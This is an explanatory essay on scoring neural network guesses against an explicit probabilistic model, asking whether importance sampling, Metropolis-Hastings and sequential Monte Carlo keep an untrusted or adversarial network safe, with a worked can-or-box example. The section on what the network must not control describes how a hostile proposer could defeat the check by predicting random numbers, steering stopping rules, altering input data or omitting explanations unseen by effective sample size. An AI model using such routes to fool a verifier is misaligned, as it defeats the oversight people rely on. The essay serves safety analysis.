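# Whether scoring neural guesses against an explicit probabilistic model makes them safe to use

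## How an explicit model scores a neural network's guesses

Amortized inference is a machine learning technique in which a neural network learns to guess the hidden causes of data, reducing the work left for a slower, more careful calculation. In one family of systems, that calculation uses a generative model, a probability model of how hidden facts arise and produce the data the system receives. The network takes in an image or a sentence and proposes explanations. In a step called the likelihood check, the generative model scores each explanation based on how probable it was beforehand and how probable it makes the data. The system then uses these scores to reweight, accept or reject the explanations.

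Nobody can read the neural network in much useful detail, but people can read the generative model if it is written as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code plus one instruction for drawing a random value and another for conditioning on an observed value. This matters for AI safety because the readable model seems to determine the answer. If it does, a poor network, or one that an adversary has trained to mislead, might do little more than waste computing time.

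### Why the model should be readable, and what that costs

A network that learns directly from data forms its own internal concepts, which may not match the ones people use when they question it. This is called an ontology mismatch. If someone asks such a network whether a shelf is clear, the answer may depend on something that usually accompanies clear shelves, such as an even patch of colour, and the person has no easy way to find out. In a program with a variable named `object` that takes the values `can` and `box`, the question at least refers to something definite.

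Not every part of the system has to be readable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and that a readable model of the world may likewise be easier to build than a readable decision-maker. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain. Using a readable model to score an opaque neural network's guesses relies on a similar assumption.

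The price of an explicit model is the arithmetic. Write z for a latent, which is a hidden fact the model reasons about, and x for the observation. The prior p(z) is the probability of z before the observation arrives. The likelihood p(x|z) is the probability of the observation if z were true (for continuous data, the probability density). Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of z once x is known:

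p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(z) p(x|z) over every possible z.

The denominator p(x) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, often written Z. It is the total probability of the observation under the model.

*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) explains that drawing z and x together is easy, since it takes one run of the program, but inferring z from x requires a sum or integral that is usually intractable. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Captcha, the distorted string of characters that a website shows to keep out bots. Summing over the possible strings takes time that grows exponentially with their length. Six characters from an alphabet of 62 letters and digits make about 57 billion strings, and each can appear in many fonts, positions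 and degrees of distortion.

Sampling methods avoid the sum by trying explanations at random and favouring the good ones, but they usually start again with each observation. A trained network is added to make this faster, and any safety benefit is a by-product. In *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Le, Baydin and Wood (2017) re-implemented an earlier sampling method for Captchas, and it took minutes per image. Their own system, in which a trained network supplied the guesses, took less than a tenth of a second.

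### A can or a box

Suppose a camera points at a shelf that holds one object, either a can or a box. A probabilistic program for this scene might look like this.

```
object  = sample(can: 0.5, box: 0.5)
picture = render(object)
observe(picture + camera noise, pixels received)
```

The `sample` line contains the prior. The `observe` line supplies the likelihood by calculating how probable the received pixels are, given the rendered picture and the assumed amount of noise. Suppose the program gives a blurry image a likelihood of 0.02 if the object is a can and 0.08 if it is a box. (Both figures would be minute for a real image, but with equal priors only their ratio affects the posterior.) Multiplying by the priors gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for the can and 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for the box. These sum to 0.05, which is the evidence, so the posterior probability of a box is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

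With two explanations nobody needs a network. With billions, the system can only examine the candidates that a proposer puts forward. The proposer is the neural network, and its proposal q(z|x) is the distribution from which the system draws candidates. Let this proposer be a bad one, which for the blurry image offers "can" nine times in ten. A plain count of its candidates would put the probability of a box at 0.1. Importance sampling corrects the count by giving each candidate an importance weight:

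w(z) = p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x).

Each can gets a weight of 0.01/0.9 = 0.0111, and each box gets 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. In a thousand draws, roughly 900 cans have a total weight of 10 and roughly 100 boxes have a total weight of 40. The boxes' share of the total weight is 40/50 = 0.8, which matches the posterior. The average weight over the thousand draws is 0.05, which matches the evidence. Van de Meent and colleagues note that this average is an unbiased estimate of the evidence and a by-product of the calculation.

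What makes it work is a cancellation. An explanation turns up with frequency q(z|x), and each appearance counts for p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x). Its average contribution is therefore p(z) p(x|z), and the proposer has dropped out of the formula. Different proposers change the weights and leave the long-run answer alone:

| How often the proposer offers "box" | Weight of a can | Weight of a box | Long-run weighted share of "box" |
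|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0111 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% (same as the prior) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 80% (same as the posterior) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.0444 | 0.8 |

When the proposal equals the posterior, all draws have equal weight. The worse the match, the more the result depends on a few rare draws with large weights. The cancellation also requires q(z|x) to be above zero wherever the posterior is, because a box that the network never proposes cannot receive any weight.

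Some systems don't use importance weights to correct the neural network's guesses. Ritchie and colleagues train a guide program, a companion to the main program with neural networks inside it, so that samples drawn directly from the guide approximately follow the posterior. In a small example in their paper, a latent is true with prior probability 0.75. The observation is 0.5, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 if the latent is true or 0 if it is false. Their hand-written guide samples "true" with probability 0.475, which they describe as the exact posterior. Bayes' rule gives 0.525 for "true" and 0.475 for "false", so they seem to have swapped the two. Samples taken directly from that guide would reproduce the error, but importance weights would correct it.

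### Where the trained guesser comes from

The idea of pairing a generative model with a network that infers causes from data goes back to the 1990s. *The Helmholtz Machine*, by Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, starts from the problem that all but the simplest generative models can produce the same pattern in exponentially many ways. As van de Meent and colleagues summarise it, the design joins a forward, generative model that predicts the world to a backward model, or recognition network, that maps a percept to a distribution over its hidden causes. The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995 trains such a pair in alternating phases. In the sleep phase, the generative model generates data and the recognition network learns to recover the causes that produced them.

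The generative model and the recognition network both learn in the Helmholtz machine and in its best-known descendant, the variational autoencoder. This doesn't suit anyone who wants a generative model that people have written or at least checked. Le and colleagues place their work in another line of research, which keeps the generative model fixed and trains only the proposals. By 2016 several groups had built networks that proposed values for the latents of one particular program. Le and colleagues set out to make this approach much less specific to the program, and called the result inference compilation. Their system takes a probabilistic program, which may make a different number of random choices on each run, and attaches an input layer and an output layer for each choice to a shared recurrent network. The network then proposes values one choice at a time, using the observation and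 the earlier choices as input.

The program supplies the training data. The system replaces every `observe` instruction with a `sample` instruction, so each run generates an observation along with its hidden causes. The network receives the observation, and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the causes that produced it. The system generates a new batch each time and uses it only once, so there is no finite training set to overfit. Training for the Captchas took about 16 million runs of the program.

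In symbols, with φ for the network's parameters, the quantity to minimise is

L(φ) = E over p(x) of KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|x; φ) ) = E over p(z,x) of [ −log q(z|x; φ) ] + constant.

Here E denotes an average, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first form contains the posterior p(z|x), which nobody can compute, but log p(z|x) does not depend on φ, so it can go into the constant. Averaging over the posterior for each x, and then over x, is the same as averaging over pairs (z, x) from the program, which can generate them on demand.

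In the shelf example, a posterior of 0.8 for "box" means that four in five of the invented images that look like the blurry one come from a box. A proposer that proposes "box" one time in ten has an average penalty of 1.86 on these images, in natural logarithms. The lowest possible average is 0.50, which a proposer reaches by proposing "box" with probability 0.8, and the difference of 1.36 is the divergence.

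Inference compilation puts the posterior first in the KL divergence, so the divergence grows without limit as the network's probability of offering "box" falls towards zero. The variational autoencoder's objective puts the proposal first, and the divergence for a network that never offers "box" is then only log 5, or about 1.61. Inference compilation therefore penalizes omissions far more severely, which suits a method that can correct wrong proportions afterwards but not omissions. Because this penalty applies only during training, it supports some conclusions about a network trained this way for long enough, but none about a network from an adversary.

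### The safety argument as five premises

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a three-part architecture for keeping an untrusted network in check. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI system can remain uninterpretable because the guarantee comes from the other components. The world model has to be trustworthy, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be understandable if possible.

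Their paper presents probabilistic programs as a promising formalism for world models. They suggest that language models might write such programs, and that the main difficulty would then probably be predictive accuracy. They allow for programs that include learned components. They also mention that a trained network can guide sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that extends and prunes many candidates in stages, and that the resulting samples can train the network. This is close to inference compilation, but here the method infers the world model itself from data. In the shelf problem, the world model is given and only the contents of the shelf are unknown.

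Dalrymple and colleagues' safeguard is a verifier that passes or blocks what the AI system does. They do not argue that a likelihood check, which only corrects what a system infers, makes a network's proposals safe to use. A verifier could well depend on such inferences, for example about whether there is a can on the shelf, so the two methods are compatible, but support for one is not support for the other. No single source seems to set out the whole case for the likelihood check, so the version below is a reconstruction.

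1. The proposer cannot change the target. Whatever the network offers, the calculation aims at the posterior of the generative model.
2. In practice the proposer offers enough of the right explanations for the calculation to get near that target.
3. The likelihood is readable, so people can inspect the rule that scores the explanations.
4. The symbols in the model mean what their names say.
5. The likelihood is right about the world and hard to game.

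If all five hold, a bad or hostile network can do little harm through its guesses, but they need very different kinds of support. The cancellation worked through above proves mathematically that the target stays the same for any network that satisfies the conditions. Whether the right explanations turn up often enough depends on the particular network, the particular observation and how many draws someone is willing to make.

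An unreadable likelihood could still be correct, and the posterior would then be no worse, but people couldn't check the likelihood by reading it. The `render` function in the shelf program, for example, could be a few pages of geometry or another trained network. If it is a network, part of the score is as opaque as the network that makes the guesses.

Readable code does not establish what its symbols refer to either. If the names `can` and `box` are swapped throughout the shelf program, and each takes over the other's numbers, the program computes the same probabilities as before. The calculation doesn't depend on the names, but people rely on them when they ask what is on the shelf.

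Inference compilation assumes that the given model "is fixed and correct", as van de Meent and colleagues put it. The Captcha results of Le and colleagues suggest how much accuracy depends on this assumption. They recognised 93.6% of Wikipedia-style and 91.0% of Facebook-style Captchas generated by their own programs, but at first fewer than 10% of 500 real images from each site. The rates on real images rose to 81% and 42%, respectively, after they had adjusted the programs several times, mainly the priors for font size and renderer noise. These figures cannot separate bad scoring from bad guessing, because the network had learned from the same mistaken programs that defined the model. Checking guesses against that model would not have exposed the programs' mistakes. Le and colleagues warn of overfitting to the model, and they would rather have a model that is too broad than one that is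 narrow and wrong.

### Three things "safe" can mean

A system can be safe in the sense that its answer becomes correct in the limit of computation. The cancellation provides this kind of safety, because the answer approaches the model's posterior as the number of draws grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. They place probabilistic inference with asymptotic convergence at level 6 and think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

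Level 8 requires bounds that apply after a finite amount of work, and level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. These correspond to a more demanding sense of "safe", in which harm is bounded at a fixed budget. The bad proposer in the shelf example converges to the right answer as the number of draws grows, but it is unreliable with only ten. If exactly one of the ten draws is a box, the weighted answer is 0.8, and if two are, it is 0.9. However, the chance that all ten are cans is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and the system then wrongly reports that there is certainly no box.

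Someone who has to act on the answer also needs a system they can rely on for the decision, and more draws may not provide that. Suppose the real probability of the blurry image, given a box, is 0.005, but the program has 0.08. The right posterior for a box is then 0.2, but an exact calculation with the program as written still returns 0.8. Even a correct 0.8 leaves a one in five chance that the object is a can, and whether a robot arm should reach for it depends on what happens if the arm grabs the wrong object. Model error also accumulates when a system acts repeatedly. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε) to the power n. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, the guaranteed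 probability is only about 37%.

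## What the scoring guarantees and on which conditions

The first premise of the safety argument is that the network cannot change which distribution the calculation targets. The table for the shelf showed this for importance weights. Metropolis-Hastings and sequential Monte Carlo, two other common ways of correcting a proposer, also give long-run answers that don't depend on the proposer. All three methods use the model's score for an explanation, s(z) = p(z) p(x|z), which a system can compute without knowing the posterior. The score equals the posterior probability of z multiplied by the evidence p(x).

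### How the proposer drops out

Suppose someone wants the posterior average of a quantity f(z), which might be 1 for a box and 0 for a can. Importance sampling draws N candidates and computes

estimate = Σ w(zᵢ) f(zᵢ) / Σ w(zᵢ), where w(z) = s(z) / q(z|x).

As N grows, the cancellation described earlier removes q from both sums, and the estimate approaches the posterior average of f. Statisticians call the estimate self-normalised because it is divided by its own total weight. Stites, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Proposals for Probabilistic Programs with Inference Combinators* that such estimates are consistent but not unbiased. They converge to the right value, but at a fixed N their average over many runs can differ from it. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the estimate is f evaluated at the network's raw guess.

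Metropolis-Hastings keeps one current explanation z and repeatedly draws another, z′, from the proposer. It moves to z′ with probability

a = min{ 1, s(z′) q(z|x) / [ s(z) q(z′|x) ] }

and otherwise stays at z, which then counts once more. The answer is the share of steps that the chain spends at each explanation. With the bad proposer for the shelf, a move from "can" to "box" has a ratio of (0.04 × 0.9)/(0.01 × 0.1) = 36, so the system always accepts it. It accepts only one in 36 moves the other way. The chain therefore leaves "can" with probability 0.1 per step and leaves "box" with probability 0.9/36 = 0.025. It spends four times as long at "box", which gives 0.8 again.

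To see why this works in general, suppose a chain already visits explanations at their posterior rates. It moves from z to z′ at a rate equal to the posterior of z, times the probability of proposing z′, times a. This equals the smaller of s(z) q(z′|x) and s(z′) q(z|x), divided by p(x). Swapping z and z′ leaves the result unchanged, so moves in both directions are equally frequent and the posterior rates persist. The proposer affects how quickly the chain explores, but not which distribution it preserves.

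Sequential Monte Carlo suits explanations that come in parts. Suppose the camera films the shelf and someone may swap the object between frames. An explanation is then a history such as can, can, box, and the network extends N histories, called particles, one frame at a time. At frame n the system multiplies each particle's weight by

sₙ(new history) / [ sₙ₋₁(old history) × q(extension) ],

where sₙ is the model's score for the history so far. *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling for Probabilistic Programs* (2015) gives the formula in this form. Over several frames, each intermediate score appears once on top and once underneath. They cancel, leaving the final score divided by the probability of having proposed the whole history, which is an ordinary importance weight.

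Between frames the system resamples: it randomly copies some particles, in proportion to their weights, and drops others. After the first blurry frame, 900 can particles with a total weight of 10 and 100 box particles with a total weight of 40 become roughly 200 can particles and 800 box particles, each with a weight of 0.05. The totals are still about 10 and 40, but most of the later computation goes to the more promising histories.

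*Properties of Marginal Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2023) proves, for a variant of this method, that the error falls at the usual rate of one over the square root of N, where N is the number of particles, and the bias at a rate of one over N. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many particles. The number needed also depends on the proposer. Perov, Le and Wood (2015), in *Data-driven Sequential Monte Carlo in Probabilistic Programming*, noted that most existing systems proposed from the prior, and found that proposals informed by the data needed considerably fewer particles. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference* (2015) nests two methods, using sequential Monte Carlo to generate the proposals for Metropolis-Hastings.

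### Every possible explanation needs a chance

The cancellation assumes that q(z|x) is above zero wherever the posterior is. *Correctness of Sequential Monte Carlo Inference for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2020) makes this the only requirement on the proposals, but applies it at every stage.

Suppose the network never offers "box". Importance sampling then assigns "can" a probability of 1. The average weight is 0.01 instead of 0.05, but nobody would notice without already knowing the evidence. A Metropolis-Hastings chain never leaves its starting point. If it starts at "can", the network never proposes "box". If it starts at "box", it rejects every proposal of "can", because q(box), in the numerator of the acceptance ratio, is zero. The posterior is still a stationary distribution of this chain, but so is every other mixture of can and box. For convergence, the chain must also be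 able to reach every explanation. In *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018) prove only stationarity for their version of Metropolis-Hastings, and note that one can combine it with other moves to meet this condition.

Gaps in coverage can be harder to spot in code. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) describes a model with two latents. The first can be any positive real number, and the second, which is between 0 and 1, exists only if the first is at least 2. The paper's faulty guide draws the first latent from a Poisson distribution, which produces only whole numbers, and omits the second whenever the first exceeds 10. The posterior gives the whole numbers a total probability of zero, so the guide misses practically all the values it should cover.

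Wang and colleagues' remedy is a type system, a set of rules that a compiler checks before the program runs. The model and the guide run as coroutines, programs that pause to exchange messages. The guide sends sampled values, and the model sends back which branch comes next. A guide type describes the permitted sequence of messages. In this example, the sequence is a positive real number, followed by either nothing or a number between 0 and 1, depending on the branch. Wang and colleagues prove that if both programs follow the same type, the guide and the posterior give positive probability to the same sets of values. Their system derived types for 25 of 29 benchmark programs, compared with 18 for an earlier type system. It requires the model and the guide to sample in the same order, which they acknowledge can be too restrictive for amortized inference.

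This kind of check is useful against a hostile network because it examines the code around the network and doesn't depend on the trained weights. If the code draws a real number from a normal distribution, and the network supplies only the mean and a positive spread, every real number remains possible. However, a possible value may come up only once in a billion draws, and a computer rounds a small enough probability to zero.

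### The system must know how often the network makes each guess

Each method divides by q(z|x), so the value it uses has to match how often the network proposes z. If the shelf proposer assigns "box" a probability of 10% but proposes it only 1% of the time, boxes contribute 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per draw and cans contribute 0.99 × 0.0111 = 0.011. The weighted share of "box" then settles at 0.27 instead of 0.8, and more draws don't correct it.

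Even for an honest network, the probability of a guess can be hard to compute. A proposer may make random internal choices before it reaches a guess, so the guess's probability is a sum over every internal path that could have led to it. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of choices. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka call such a proposer a proposal program, and they replace the sum with an estimate. The system runs the program once and keeps its output z, then runs it another K − 1 times with the output fixed at z and the internal choices left free. It averages the probability of z given the internal choices over all K runs and divides s(z) by this average. They prove that importance sampling stays consistent for any K, even K = 1. For Metropolis-Hastings, the system makes a similar estimate for the reverse move, and the posterior remains stationary.

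The average must include the run that produced z. Suppose the shelf proposer flips a hidden fair coin and proposes "box" with probability 0.18 after heads and 0.02 after tails, or 0.1 overall. With K = 1, a box gets a weight of 0.04/0.18 = 0.22 after heads and 0.04/0.02 = 2 after tails. Nine in ten box proposals follow heads, so the average weight is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, which matches the correct weight of 0.04/0.1. If the system flipped a fresh coin for the estimate, it would get the probability of "box" right on average, but not its reciprocal. Boxes would then have an average weight of 1.11, and the long-run answer would be 0.92. The weight itself must be right on average, and an unbiased estimate of q doesn't ensure that.

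Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka also require a stronger form of coverage, in which every output is possible after any set of internal choices. Their proofs apply only to discrete choices, although their demonstration uses continuous ones. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023) uses similar proposals in sequential Monte Carlo. These proposals can generate and transform extra variables, and their densities need not be computable. The software works out the weights, so users don't have to derive them by hand. *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022) handles an intractable proposal density with a nested round of inference. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, in its summary of *SMCP3* (2023), connects this work to alignment. It says an AI system needs calibrated uncertainty because it should act cautiously or ask questions when it is unsure what people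 want.

Another approach is to build samplers only from parts that keep the weights correct. Stites and colleagues provide four such parts, called inference combinators. `propose` uses one program's samples as proposals for another, `compose` runs programs in sequence, `extend` adds auxiliary variables to a target, and `resample` copies samples according to their weights. Each preserves a property called strict proper weighting. For the shelf, this means that for any function h, the average of w × h(z) over many runs equals the sum of s(z) h(z) over every z. Stites and colleagues prove by induction that every sampler built from these parts has the property, including samplers with neural proposals.

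Combinators also allow the network and the model to use different variables. If the network proposes an object but not its rotation, the system draws the rotation from the prior. The rotation's prior probability then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. But the method requires the system to compute the conditional density of every variable it samples or observes.

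### What the network must not control

These proofs hold for any q that meets the conditions, even if it comes from a network supplied by an adversary who has read the model and seen the picture. They do not cover a network that can affect anything in the calculation other than q.

If the network can change the model, it can change the posterior. This could happen through training, without a security breach. A variational autoencoder trains the network and the model together, and its objective equals the log evidence minus the divergence between the network's guesses and the posterior. Training can therefore raise the objective by changing the model so that its posterior is closer to the network's guesses. Stites and colleagues note that the objective's gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of the log evidence. The cancellation would still hold for the finished model, but the network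 would have influenced which model training produced.

The data need the same protection, because if a network crops or cleans the picture before the model scores it, the calculation converges to the correct posterior for the altered picture rather than the original.

Less obviously, a network could also control the outcome by predicting the system's random numbers. Suppose the system draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "can" if the number is below q(can). If the network predicts that the next number is 0.95, it can set q(can) to 0.96 for that draw. If it adjusts q(can) this way on every draw, the system picks "can" every time, even though each reported probability matches the rule that the system applied.

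The guarantee also depends on the stopping rule. Suppose a system runs Metropolis-Hastings and returns the last explanation in the chain. If the network ends the run whenever the chain reaches "can", the answer is always "can", even though every step used the correct acceptance ratio.

It is safer for the network to output only the parameters of a distribution, such as the probability of each object, and for separate code to draw the candidate, calculate its density, score it and decide when to stop. That code then has to be correct. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes GenJAX, a language that separates `simulate`, which runs a program and records its random choices, from `assess`, which calculates the probability of such a record. An importance sampler uses `simulate` to guess and `assess` to check the guess, and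 the compiler can run many copies in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). In one test, running time stayed nearly constant as the number of samples grew, as long as the GPU had spare memory. The paper proves, for a small formal version of the language, that the conversion to parallel code is correct for both models and inference. In practice, users also depend on the compiler, the numerical libraries and the random number generator.

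### Uses that look like correction

Some systems use best-of-N, which draws N guesses, scores each with the model and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. It resembles importance sampling, but it doesn't divide by q, and it returns only one guess. The table compares best-of-N with picking one of the N guesses at random in proportion to their importance weights. Both methods use the bad proposer for the shelf, and the correct answer is 0.8.

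| Candidates drawn | Chance that best-of-N answers "box" | Chance that a weighted random pick answers "box" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.8 |

Best-of-N is guaranteed to return a candidate with the highest likelihood among the N. If there are finitely many explanations and the proposer can propose all of them, it eventually finds the one with the highest likelihood overall. It doesn't measure how probable that explanation is, and it ignores the prior. If only 1% of objects on the shelf were boxes, the posterior for a box would be about 4%, but best-of-N would still return "box". Ranking by s(z) would account for the prior, but the output would still be one explanation with no measure of uncertainty.

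This kind of search can be turned into a sound proposer. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka start with RANSAC, an algorithm that fits lines through random pairs of points and keeps the line with the most points close to it. RANSAC alone can return only a limited set of lines, so it can't cover the posterior. They add random noise to the line, using a network to predict how much, and give the result an importance weight. With six particles, this produced significantly more accurate samples than a purely neural proposal, at comparable speed. *Iterated sampling importance resampling with adaptive number of proposals* (2025) uses weighted selection as a Markov chain update. Each round includes the current explanation among the candidates and picks one at random by weight, which keeps the posterior stationary even when N is small.

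A network can also just choose where a Markov chain starts. If the chain's own moves preserve the posterior and can reach every explanation, the long-run answer is the same from any start. The system doesn't need to know q, and the network doesn't have to cover the posterior. Suppose a chain on the shelf picks its next proposal with a fair coin. If the network starts it at "can", the chance of finding it at "box" is 0.5 after one step and 0.79 after five. In a large problem, though, the start may affect the results for longer than it is practical to run the chain. *GenSBI* (2026), a toolkit for inferring the parameters of scientific simulators, describes pipelines that refine a neural estimate with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Metropolis-Hastings. This refinement can correct a bad starting estimate if the chain scores explanations with the explicit model and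 runs for long enough.

Variational inference omits the correction. Training brings q(z|x) close to the posterior, and the system then reports q itself, so its answer for "box" would be the bad proposer's 0.1. It guarantees only that the average of log w(z) over the network's draws is never higher than log p(x). For the bad proposer, the average is −4.14 and the log evidence is −3.00. The gap of 1.15 (from the unrounded figures) is the divergence from the network's distribution to the posterior, but in a larger problem nobody could calculate it without knowing the evidence.

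Wang and colleagues describe their guarantee for variational inference as partial, because matching types ensure only that the divergence is well defined. Becker, Lew and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* that probabilistic programming languages typically implement variational methods without explicit correctness arguments. Importance weights would restore the correction, but the system would then have to score every draw with the model, and the network would have to meet the same conditions as any other proposer.

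## Explanations the network never proposes

The second premise is that, in practice, the network proposes the right explanations often enough. A nonzero chance of proposing each one doesn't ensure this, because the chance can be too small to matter. Suppose that, given the blurry image, the network proposes "box" once in a million draws and "can" the rest of the time. Each "can" then has a weight of almost exactly 0.01, and each "box" has a weight of 0.04/0.000001 = 40,000. In the long run, the estimated probability of "box" is still 0.8.

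If the system draws 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one is a box is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of runs, all 1,000 candidates are cans, and the system reports with certainty that the object is a can, even though the model would score a box four times as high.

The weights don't reveal the omission. People commonly judge a set of weights by its effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

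This is roughly the number of independent draws from the posterior that would give an equally accurate answer. It equals N when all N weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The table compares the bad proposer from earlier with the new one, using 1,000 draws each.

| Proposer | Boxes drawn | Reported probability of a box | Estimated evidence (true value 0.05) | Effective sample size |
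|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Box" one time in ten | 100 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 155 |
| "Box" once in a million, 99.9% of runs | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| "Box" once in a million, 0.1% of runs | 1 | 0.9998 | 40 | 1 |

The proposer that misses the box has a perfect effective sample size of 1,000, while the one that gets the answer right has a mediocre one. If the first proposer does propose a box, its effective sample size falls to 1. Its evidence estimate is still right on average, but no single run of this length returns a value close to the correct 0.05. A run returns about 0.01 with probability 0.999 and about 40 with probability 0.001, and 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 40 = 0.05.

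Trained networks fail in this way too. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, used a target distribution made of eight separate clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that matched one cluster exactly missed 87% of the probability, yet its effective sample size was at least 97.9% of the number of draws. Trained networks that reached two of the eight clusters missed 78–87% of the probability, and their effective sample sizes were 91–97% of the number of draws. Xu proves that if a sampler reproduces the target perfectly on some region and never samples outside it, its weights are all equal, no matter how much probability lies outside. Its evidence estimate then converges to Z × (1 − M), where Z is the true evidence and M is the missing share of the posterior. In the shelf example, that is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.01.

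*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) describes another way to estimate the effective sample size, using draws from the target posterior instead of from the network. This estimate would be about one effective draw per 640,000, low enough to reveal the problem. But it requires posterior samples, and the system uses the network because it doesn't have any.

### How many draws would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of draws needed is, under a certain condition, about

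N ≈ exp( KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|x) ) ).

Inference compilation minimises this same divergence, with the posterior as the first argument. Reducing it by 1 cuts the required draws by a factor of about 2.7.

The condition concerns the ratio r(z) = p(z|x)/q(z|x), the importance weight divided by the evidence. The posterior average of log r(z) is the KL divergence. If log r(z) typically differs from that average by s, then exp(KL + a few times s) draws are enough and exp(KL − a few times s) are too few. The estimate is therefore informative when s is small compared with the divergence, which Chatterjee and Diaconis say is fairly common in large systems.

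One of their examples is the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The target coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal uses a fair coin. The divergence is 8.2, so about 3,700 draws should be needed. With 200 tosses the divergence doubles and the estimate rises to 14 million. A proposer with a modest error on each of many independent latents can therefore need an impractical number of draws.

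The shelf doesn't meet the condition. The new proposer's divergence is 10.55, which suggests about 38,000 draws, but that many draws have only a 4% chance of including a box. The ratio r is 800,000 for a box and 0.2 for a can, so log r is either 13.6 or −1.6, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Moving one standard deviation either way from the divergence gives a range of about 90 to 17 million draws.

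Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a version for the probability of a single event, which replaces the posterior with the posterior restricted to that event. For "box" this leaves only one explanation and no spread, so the formula gives exactly a million draws. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, sharpen this into a necessary and sufficient condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. When the explanation is drawn from the restricted posterior, the ratio at that explanation, divided by N, must shrink to zero. The expected number of draws that hit the event must therefore grow without limit. A million draws on the shelf yield one box on average, and 37% of such runs contain none. Estimating the boxes' total weight to within about 10% takes around 100 boxes, or 100 million draws.

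None of these formulas tells an operator when to stop, because they all require the posterior.

### A lower bound without an upper bound

The evidence estimate looks like a natural warning sign, since it was five times too low on the shelf. Its errors are lopsided, however. The estimate is never negative and its average is Z, or less than Z if the proposer omits something altogether. Markov's inequality then limits how often it can be much too high:

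Pr( estimate ≥ a × Z ) ≤ 1/a.

With a = 20, an estimate of 0.01 shows with 95% confidence that the evidence is above 0.0005. Nothing comparable limits how often the estimate is too low. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that a lower bound only requires pointing to regions with high posterior probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no more probability elsewhere.

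The posterior probability of a can is its score divided by the evidence, so a lower bound on the evidence gives only an upper bound on that probability. Anyone who wants to rely on the can needs a lower bound on its probability, which requires an upper bound on the evidence. If the observation consists of whole-number pixel values, no likelihood can exceed 1, which gives a crude upper bound. The unexamined half of the prior can then contribute at most 0.5, so the evidence is at most 0.51 and the probability of a can is at least 2%. This bound is useless for a real image, because its likelihoods are minute.

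Posterior samples would give a much better bound. On the shelf, the average of 1/p(x|z) over the exact posterior is 0.8/0.08 + 0.2/0.02 = 20, and its reciprocal is the true evidence, 0.05. By the same Markov argument, this kind of estimate is a probable upper bound. But if the samples come from the faulty system, they are all cans, so the average is 50 and the supposed upper bound is 0.02, below the true value.

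If the program itself generates an image of a box, that box is an exact sample from the posterior given the image, with no inference needed. This is also why inference compilation can train on simulated pairs. Grosse and colleagues use such a sample in bidirectional Monte Carlo. One calculation works in small steps from the prior to the posterior and gives a probable lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Another starts from the exact sample, runs the steps in reverse, and gives a probable upper bound. When the logarithms of the two bounds differ by less than 1, the estimated logarithm is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few units. For real data, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound. They also warn against relying on agreement between different estimators, since very different algorithms have produced nearly the same wrong value with high apparent confidence.

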